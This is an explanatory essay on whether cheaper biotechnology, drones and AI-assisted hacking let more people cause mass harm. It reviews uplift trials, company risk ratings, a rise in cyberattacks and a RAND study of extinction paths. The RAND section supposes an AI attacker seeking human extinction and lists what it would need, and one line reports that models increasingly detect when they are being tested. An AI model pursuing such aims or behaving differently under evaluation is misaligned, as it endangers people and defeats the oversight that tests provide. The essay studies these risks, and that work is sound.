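Mueller's examples are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, and Kennedy's prediction of 15 or 20 nuclear powers would fit among them. But Mueller also describes leaders who underestimated Japan and Hitler before the Second World War, so people have misjudged threats in both directions. His list consists of states whose strength or boldness Americans overrated, and a weapon that one person could use to kill a billion would be a different kind of danger. When he says that the United States could absorb an attack, he means that it would survive as a country. Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters fit his case well, because they were horrifying but neither came close to toppling a government.

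### Would fewer willing people make the world safer?

If the danger comes from a small minority, one remedy is to make that minority smaller. Lankford and Silver recommend that the media stop giving killers the fame they want, and that courts take guns from people who show warning signs, which are more common when killers plan for a long time. Torres mentions philosophers who have discussed using drugs or genetic engineering to increase empathy.

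Bostrom expects little from this, since by his estimate halving the number of willing people would prevent only 5 to 10 per cent of disasters. For larger cuts, the result depends on how uncertain people are about the number of attackers a new weapon would require:

share of disasters prevented = log₁₀(reduction factor) ÷ orders of magnitude of uncertainty

| Willing people cut to | Orders of magnitude | Prevented if the uncertainty covers three orders | Prevented if it covers six |
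|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 0.3 | 10% | 5% |
| A tenth | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| A hundredth | 2 | 67% | 33% |

Even a campaign that turned 99 of every 100 would-be destroyers away from violence would leave between a third and two-thirds of the disasters.

In the survival formula, by contrast, halving P halves the yearly risk whenever that risk is small. Bostrom asks whether there are enough willing people to bring about devastation at all, and assumes they are certain to act once they have the weapon. In the formula, attacks are chance events spread over time, so having fewer willing people delays the catastrophe, which is useful mainly if defences are on the way.

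Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology. If it at first requires specialist training and a particular kind of laboratory, few people can misuse it, and he thinks that screening applicants to such laboratories more closely could make a meaningful difference until other protections are ready. The anthrax letters support him if the FBI was right that the sender was a mentally disturbed man who worked in a government laboratory. Checking a few thousand specialists is also a far smaller task than changing the minds of one person in a million across the world.

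Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the minority willing to use such weapons as a fixed group. People join and leave it, and he thinks totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them, is a major reason they join. Some adopt a movement's contempt for life, while others suffer under such a movement and come to despise humanity, as Ye Wenjie does in Liu Cixin's novel. Bostrom's main remedy is much more surveillance, but Ćirković fears that surveillance and global policing would slowly turn oppressive and radicalise more people, and that the larger number of dangerous people would then seem to justify more surveillance. He would fund deradicalisation instead, and suspects that people who turned against the world because they hated tyranny may be easier to win back, since they began with a moral objection.

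Ćirković's main illustration is a work of fiction, and the real cases fit his argument unevenly. Asahara, Ivins, Kaczynski and the Columbine killers all grew up in democracies or spent their adult lives in one. But Aum found most of its members in Russia just after seven decades of Soviet rule, as Ćirković would predict, though the economic chaos of those years explains it equally well. Torres argues that climate change and the loss of species will also create recruits, by producing the kind of social stress in which apocalyptic movements grow.

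By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the number of people willing to use such weapons would add only 5 to 10 per cent to the disasters. Repression would therefore have to multiply their number many times over to outweigh the benefit of a surveillance system that stopped attacks. It could do more harm by embittering the few people who already have dangerous skills, since one such scientist might be enough to cause a disaster.

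## Biotechnology and AI assistance: does a lower price give more people the ability?

Most writers who expect mass destruction to become cheap expect it to happen through biology. Joy's self-copying organisms, the diseases in Sotos's and Cooper's models and the engineered pathogen that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse all depend on many people being able to do what only specialists could do before. Two trends suggest this may be happening. The price of working with DNA has fallen sharply, and since 2025 AI models have beaten expert virologists on written tests. It is less clear how much either trend has increased the number of people who can do this work.

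### The price of DNA

DNA carries genetic information as a string made up of four kinds of chemical letter. Reading DNA means working out the order of the letters in a sample, and writing it means making a string in a chosen order. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what the laboratories it funds spend to read one human genome, which is about three billion letters long.

| Date | Cost of reading one human genome |
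|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2010 | $29,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,250 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about 180,000 in less than 21 years, halving every 14 months on average. Most of the fall came in the few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at once. Between 2015 and 2022 the cost fell by only a little more than half, though manufacturers have since advertised prices of around $100.

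Writing DNA has become cheaper too, but more slowly. Companies charged several dollars a letter for made-to-order genes in the early 2000s and around ten cents by the late 2010s. The price of a 1,000-letter gene fell from several thousand dollars to about a hundred.

These are unit prices. A customer who orders a gene pays a company to make it and doesn't learn how to do so. The institute's figures also leave out most of the cost of interpreting a genome, which takes expertise. The series is good evidence that more people can buy this work, but poor evidence of how many could do anything difficult with what they bought.

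### What the price leaves out

Much of the remaining barrier is tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biological risk nonprofit SecureBio, explain that the term covers expert judgement that could be written down but hasn't been, muscle memory, and know-how that exists only in a team that works together. They think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn.

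| Skill | Time a beginner needs |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Explaining a failure that no manual covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on people's inexperience to prevent misuse. Basic competence is common. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, including some still at school, enter a competition to engineer new biological systems. The more important claim, that basic competence would be enough for the simplest kind of misuse, rests on their own judgement, drawn from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

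Time and repeated failure are also barriers. If a project has ten stages and a beginner has an even chance of getting each one right, only about one beginner in 1,000 would finish without a mistake. People can repeat a failed stage, but only if they notice the failure, and each repetition takes weeks, materials and patience. Free DNA would make some repetitions cheaper without improving the odds at any stage. Good advice could improve the odds at every stage, so AI matters more to the argument than the price of DNA.

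### Skill and motive in the same person

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up Joy's warning in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, and that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill strangers, while a disturbed loner who does want to can't acquire the skill.

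Amodei fears that AI could break this pattern by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. He worries less about a model providing facts than about it helping when something goes wrong.

Amodei names Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions to his pattern. Aum is a partial counterexample. Its leaders attracted chemistry and biology graduates from good universities, who worked on weapons for years, so an organisation can recruit skill that its founder lacks. But the cult's biological attacks failed, even though its scientists had training, money and motive. Amodei thinks none of the three used a contagious disease because they lacked the ability. Ivins may have had another reason, since according to the FBI he did not want to cause mass death.

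Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon, as Bostrom guesses, and one in 100,000 has the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people in the world with both would be 0.08. If skilled people were ten times less likely than others to have the motive, it would be 0.008. If AI gave everybody the skill, it would be 8,200. Breaking the link between skill and a peaceful character accounts for only a factor of ten in that millionfold rise. The rest comes from more people gaining the skill, so the argument depends mostly on how much AI really helps.

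Amodei also raises an objection he thinks critics neglect, that people may not use a weapon merely because they can. Biological attacks could infect the attacker, they don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and months of careful work may require more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He would bet against attacks beginning the instant they became widely possible, but he considers a lack of motive flimsy protection. Motives change, ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were, and the wrong motive has to appear only once. He sees a serious risk that, over a few years and among millions of people, someone will carry out a major attack that could kill millions or more. Several million deaths would still be less than 1 per cent of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

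### Tests on a computer

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The test did not measure whether an untrained person could get such answers from the model and use them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied the first half of that problem. They gave problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Some had access to several AI models and some only to the internet. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

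Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so many participants must have overruled good answers or asked poor questions.

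The models in that study date from 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's flagship model, released in November 2026. The testers found it highly capable across their biology tests but not a distinct leap over earlier models, with some scores higher and others lower. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents now do better than the median expert on some tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation.

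Other recent tests come closer to a working scientist's decisions, and the models do worse on them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave each AI agent the evidence available at the time, and asked it to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness should hinder novices more than specialists, who may be able to supply the hint.

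Because there were only 20 tasks, the margin of error on the top scores runs from about 34 to 49 per cent. Reilly and colleagues also graded the agents by comparing their choices with what one laboratory did, and a different choice might sometimes have worked as well.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw results, because older tests used tidy images that scientists had picked for publication. Real laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Stephen Turner, 2026) describes another OpenAI test, a simulated laboratory where GPT-6.2 had to modify the DNA of harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. A simulation can test planning, but not the physical handling of materials.

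### Tests in a laboratory

The largest hands-on laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, 81 per cent of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no written procedures and no teacher.

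The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

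So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a huge effect from 2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

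The trial also bears on price, because participants had free equipment, free materials and an hourly wage, and 94 per cent still failed to finish the core tasks. Nine people did finish within eight weeks and without a teacher, four of them with AI and five without. More than half of each group managed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Jia and colleagues are therefore right that some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire than is commonly thought, but acquiring it was not enough for most participants to finish all the core tasks.

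In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND offered another explanation for the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the notebooks and AI conversations from one task that began with a choice of materials. It found that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The original coding had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. With only 12 successes among them, the problem seemed to be a lack of hands-on skill, but the notebooks showed that many had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones.

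The AI models had often given bad advice at this point, although it required only reasoning and no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial might find a larger effect.

We can estimate a rough upper limit on that effect for this one task. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received perfect advice, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This probably overstates the gain, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. Better advice might have doubled the success rate, but more than half of the people who received it would still have failed.

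A modest benefit at each stage could compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of ten independent stages, the whole project would be about 29 times as likely to succeed. There was little sign of this in the trial, where the estimated benefit for the three core tasks together was a factor of 1.3. But that estimate is very uncertain, and nobody has run a trial of a complete project.

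Hong and colleagues deliberately left out some of the hardest parts. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. They were also novices working alone, whereas Aum had a team. The people who currently use AI for worrying biology may already be trained. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude model for research that the company found concerning, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Doing risky research does not prove that someone wants to kill, and companies may notice experts more easily because experts ask precise questions. Still, a trial of students is a poor guide to how much AI would help trained people.

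### How AI companies rate their models

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model might be before anyone has run a months-long trial. In mid-2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, and did the same for three later models in the series. Amodei writes that the company's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Their range is compatible with a doubling at a typical task, but not a tripling.

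OpenAI uses the rating "High" for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It first applied that rating in July 2025, to an agent version of ChatGPT, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model met the threshold. It uses a higher rating, "Critical", for models that could help experts create dangerous new threats or could carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for each rating.

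The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the same pattern across the industry. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That caution is sensible when a mistake could do so much harm, but failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it. The number of models with high ratings is therefore a poor estimate of how many people have gained the ability. The report also warns that tests might miss a dangerous ability, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

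Company trials often measure how well people plan. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet. The assessors thought none of the plans were fully workable. The developer Reflection ran a small trial to see whether novices could plan better with its Beam model than with Kimi K3, which was already available. The result was not statistically significant. That comparison measures the extra risk from one more release, which could be zero even if both models were dangerous. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists what the trial left out: manual skill, troubleshooting, access to materials and equipment, and whether any plan would work. The company has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

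Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, wrote a 2026 preprint on how such measurements differ from an estimate of real-world risk. Making that estimate also requires judging how many people would try, how many would get past the stages that no trial covers, and how far an outbreak would spread.

### Forecasts of the risk

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to make such judgements. The participants first predicted the outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues, before anyone knew the result.

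| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the basics are for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups could be partly chance. All three groups expected AI to help more than it did.

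The forecasters then estimated the chance that people would cause, on purpose or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

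Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how new trial results would change their estimates. The median forecast for 2028 would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded. A tenfold increase in novices' success would raise the risk about fourfold. The forecasters evidently think that lack of skill is one of several barriers, and that many of the outbreaks they fear would come from accidents or from people who are already trained.

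At an annual risk of 0.3 per cent, the median wait for such an outbreak would be about 230 years, and at 1.3 per cent about 50. But the forecasters expected only 7 per cent of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice explained many of the failures, and before the models of late 2026 existed, so some would probably give higher figures now. Bostrom's definition of devastation requires about 12,000 times as many deaths as the outbreak they were asked about, and they gave no estimate for anything on that scale.

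## Small drones and AI-assisted hacking: what happened when destructive tools became cheap

Small drones and AI-assisted hacking became both cheap and easy, which gave large numbers of people the means to attack, whereas in biology the materials became cheaper but the work stayed hard. Drones and hacking are therefore the best evidence about the later steps of the argument: whether people use a weapon once they can get it, whether defences stop them, and how much total damage the attacks do.

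### Drones at the price of a phone

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly camera drone, for $679. Armed groups soon adapted machines like it. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that about 70 drones had flown over the battle for Mosul in a single day, and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped.

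The war in Ukraine led to the mass production of attack drones. The most common type is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from its camera. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them for about $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. The United Nations human rights mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 577 in 2025, about 23 per cent of that year's civilian deaths.

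Criminals and insurgents also adopted small drones. Mexico's army recorded five bomb attacks by drone in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has used armed drones since 2023. In October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The health ministry counted 89 dead, and no group claimed responsibility. It was one of the deadliest drone attacks outside a war between states, but its toll did not exceed the hundreds of people that Kevin Kelly's experts thought one person could kill.

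Drones kill many people in Ukraine because both armies use them in enormous numbers. Britain's defence ministry estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. If Ukraine had used all 4.5 million drones and they had caused all of those casualties, each casualty would still have taken about 11 drones. At that rate, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take more than 13 billion drones and cost about $8 trillion, even if every casualty died.

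Civilians would be easier targets than soldiers, who have trenches and jammers. Drones that need no pilot, like the insect-sized ones that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, could also attack in much larger numbers. But only a state or a very large organisation could assemble such a force, even though almost anyone can get a single drone.

### The autumn of 2026

Hacking became cheap later than drones did, and more suddenly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates. But in late September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

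AI-driven hacking tools were already spreading. Companies use automated tools to attack their own systems and find the weak points, and in July somebody released a free one driven by AI. The FBI says criminals were using it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The tool disappeared from its public host on 8 October, but that did not stop its spread. A search of the internet between June and late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for it, and 7,596 of them first turned up after the removal. Some belong to researchers, so the count overstates the number of attackers. Software like this is harder to control than enrichment equipment, which inspectors can look for, because anyone with a copy can make another.

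On 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the officials credited the tools with speed, exhaustive searching and low running costs, but said that none of the weaknesses under attack was new. They judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen.

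Some AI-assisted hacks now take little skill. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and gave the AI agent only basic instructions, according to Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

Japan has the best figures, because its privacy regulator requires companies to report breaches within days of discovering them.

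| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate rose fivefold in a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that 588 of the October cases affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and only four affected more than 10 million. Between April and mid-October the breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, or about two for every person in Japan. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the total counts many people more than once and leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

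The figures count reports, though, and one attack can produce many. On 13 November attackers breached a customer-data service run by the company Plaid, exposing data from about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). It is reasonable to infer that AI explains most of the rise, but this remains an inference because the regulator's numbers don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

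A Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), found similar but less uniform results. Many firms reported increases of 30 to 100 per cent in October, but two saw no increase over the year before. Rapid7 handled 41 per cent more incidents than in October 2025, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Most of these firms sell help to victims and so have some interest in raising alarm, which makes the flat results more believable.

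On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October to automate campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current official term for AI.) The warning includes no victims' names or incident counts. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" automated attacks on federal, state and local bodies. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI.

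The British judgement that nothing was new may not hold for long. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring remarks about old weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that it did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. Good security practice mostly closes known holes, so it protects less well against an attacker who can discover unknown ones.

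### What an attack costs, and what it costs to stop

People often judge the offence-defence balance by comparing the prices of the attacker's and defender's weapons. Russia's long-range Shahed drones cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, and an American Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs about $4 million. By that measure the defender is far worse off, and no country could afford to meet a large drone campaign with Patriots alone.

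But defenders change what they use. Ukraine first relied on machine guns and electronic jamming, and by 2025 it was also building small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars apiece, which reverses the comparison. Both armies hung nets over roads. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. The attacker's real price is therefore:

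cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If a $590 drone gets through 20 to 40 per cent of the time, each one that gets through costs between about $1,500 and $3,000. That is still far less than the price of a tank, which is worth millions, and drones remain one of the main causes of death at the front. Defences have raised the cost of a successful drone attack, but such attacks are still common. Each side responds to the other's changes within months, so any estimate of the balance between attack and defence quickly goes out of date.

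A hacking attempt costs almost nothing. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and one in 100 succeeds, so each success costs $1,000. If good security practice stopped 95 per cent of those successes, each remaining one would cost $20,000, and many criminals would turn to something else. If the cost of an attempt then fell tenfold, each success would cost $2,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the NCSC can be right both that basic precautions work and to expect more breaches.

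AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that flaws were being found and fixed faster than ever, and that the Linux project alone had repaired more than a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Unlike an air defence, a software repair can be copied by everyone for free once somebody has written it, but installing it is harder. CyberScoop reports that a wave of hurried repairs appears to have caused some of the recent outages in the United States, and European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a common web programming language.

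Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offence poses technical problems and defence political ones. An attacker doesn't care if an AI agent breaks something in a stranger's network, but a hospital has to protect its own systems and needs permission, money and staff before it changes anything. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the long run. He likens the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth, since organisations that replace their neglected systems will be harder to attack afterwards.

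### Who falls behind

Defenders differ widely in ways that an average balance doesn't show. On 29 October alone, the Israeli security company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, according to Claims Journal. Another firm had five times as many calls from its regular customers. When help runs short, companies that already have contracts are likely to get it first, and small organisations seldom have them. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, before the current wave, 35 per cent of small organisations called their own cyber resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022.

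A small firm that rents its software from a competent supplier gets better protection than it could provide itself, but the supplier's failures also affect the firm, as happened to Plaid's customers.

Poorer states have similar trouble. In the same survey, 15 per cent of respondents in Europe and North America doubted that their country could respond to a major attack on its infrastructure, compared with 36 per cent in Africa and 42 per cent in Latin America. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a criminal gang crippled its finance ministry and other agencies. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would enable more states and private groups to break into systems, and that the divide would grow between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't. Protection against drones also goes to those who can pay for it. Ukraine has foreign money and its own drone industry,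 while most armies in the Sahel have neither.

The strongest defenders adapted, but an attacker who wants money can move on to the weakest, and general improvements in security may not reach those defenders in time.

### Many attacks, limited harm

In both cases, people used the tools soon after gaining access to them. Criminals took up the hacking tool within weeks of its release, and drone attacks in Mexico increased fifty-fold in three years. This supports the argument's third step, at least for people with ordinary motives. Most hackers want money, so they need victims who can still pay. Attackers also have limited time. When one American company gave in to a ransom demand, the attackers replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait.

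The total harm has three parts:

total harm = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

Cheap tools raised the first sharply. Defence holds down the second, and the third has mostly stayed small. The worst exception of the autumn was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. Matching half of the world's output would take about 10,000 such thefts a year, and a theft moves wealth without necessarily destroying the ability to produce it. Deaths are rarer still. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier the year before had contributed to one patient's death. Attacks on power or water systems could kill many more, so this record is not an upper limit on the harm.

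The reasoning depends on the harm per success staying roughly fixed. Each drone explodes only once, so defenders who stop 95 of 100 drones prevent about 95 per cent of the deaths. But suppose 100 attackers each try to release something that spreads by itself, and any single release could reach the whole population. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one got through, and five releases might do nearly as much harm as a hundred. To keep the chance of any success to 5 per cent, defenders would need a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

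In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a self-spreading program aimed at Ukraine. It reached companies around the world within hours and did about $10 billion of damage by the American government's estimate, although Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw three months earlier. Victims such as the shipping company Maersk rebuilt their networks within weeks. A self-spreading biological weapon would be harder to recover from, because deaths can't be reversed and a vaccine takes far longer to make and hand out than a software fix.

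Defenders against drones and hackers also learned from thousands of attacks that each did limited damage. Defenders against an engineered disease might not get that practice, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic. People misused the hacking tool within weeks, so protection against a self-spreading weapon would have to be in place before the means to make one became common. It would also have to reach the small organisations and poor states that are now the slowest to get protection.

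## From mass death to extinction: the 2025 RAND study and its critics

To cause extinction, a self-spreading weapon that got past every defence would also have to kill people on remote islands and in polar settlements. The argument's fifth step, from devastation to extinction, depends on its doing so. In May 2025 a team at RAND published a study of that step. The study considered an attack by an artificial intelligence, but many of its findings concern how hard it would be for any attacker to kill everyone.

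### Could anything kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

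The team thought that even if an attacker launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and cooling would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, there might be far more of them. But the 8,200 attackers implied by Bostrom's one-in-a-million guess would have to set off more than one bomb each, on average, to match the number that the nine nuclear states already own.

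Disease came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out that a deliberately engineered disease might do worse. The main obstacle was that communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, and the attacker would somehow have to reach them. A simple sum shows how much this matters:

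survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If a disease infected everybody and killed 99.99 per cent of them, 820,000 people would survive. If it killed everybody it infected but missed 1 per cent of humanity, 82 million would.

The team did not think ordinary global warming could end the species, because people could move as far as the poles. Deliberately disrupting the climate might cause extinction, but only if it were done on an industrial scale and hidden from international monitors for years. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis. The team could not say what AI would contribute to such an effort.

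According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. If so, far fewer people could cause extinction than could cause devastation. The 500 careless button-holders whom Torres imagined might end civilisation within a decade, but they would not kill all the survivors through carelessness. Only people who wanted extinction could do that, and hardly any known attacker has wanted it.

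That conclusion covers only the threats the team studied. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a possible exception, synthetic "mirror bacteria", which leading biologists warned in 2024 might infect people, animals and plants. Survivors on an island would be much less safe from an organism that also attacked their crops.

### What a human attacker would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. A human group with cheap weapons would need versions of most of them.

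| What an AI would need | What a human group with cheap weapons would need |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | The same objective, including the group's own deaths |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | The weapon itself, which is cheap, and a way to reach every community |
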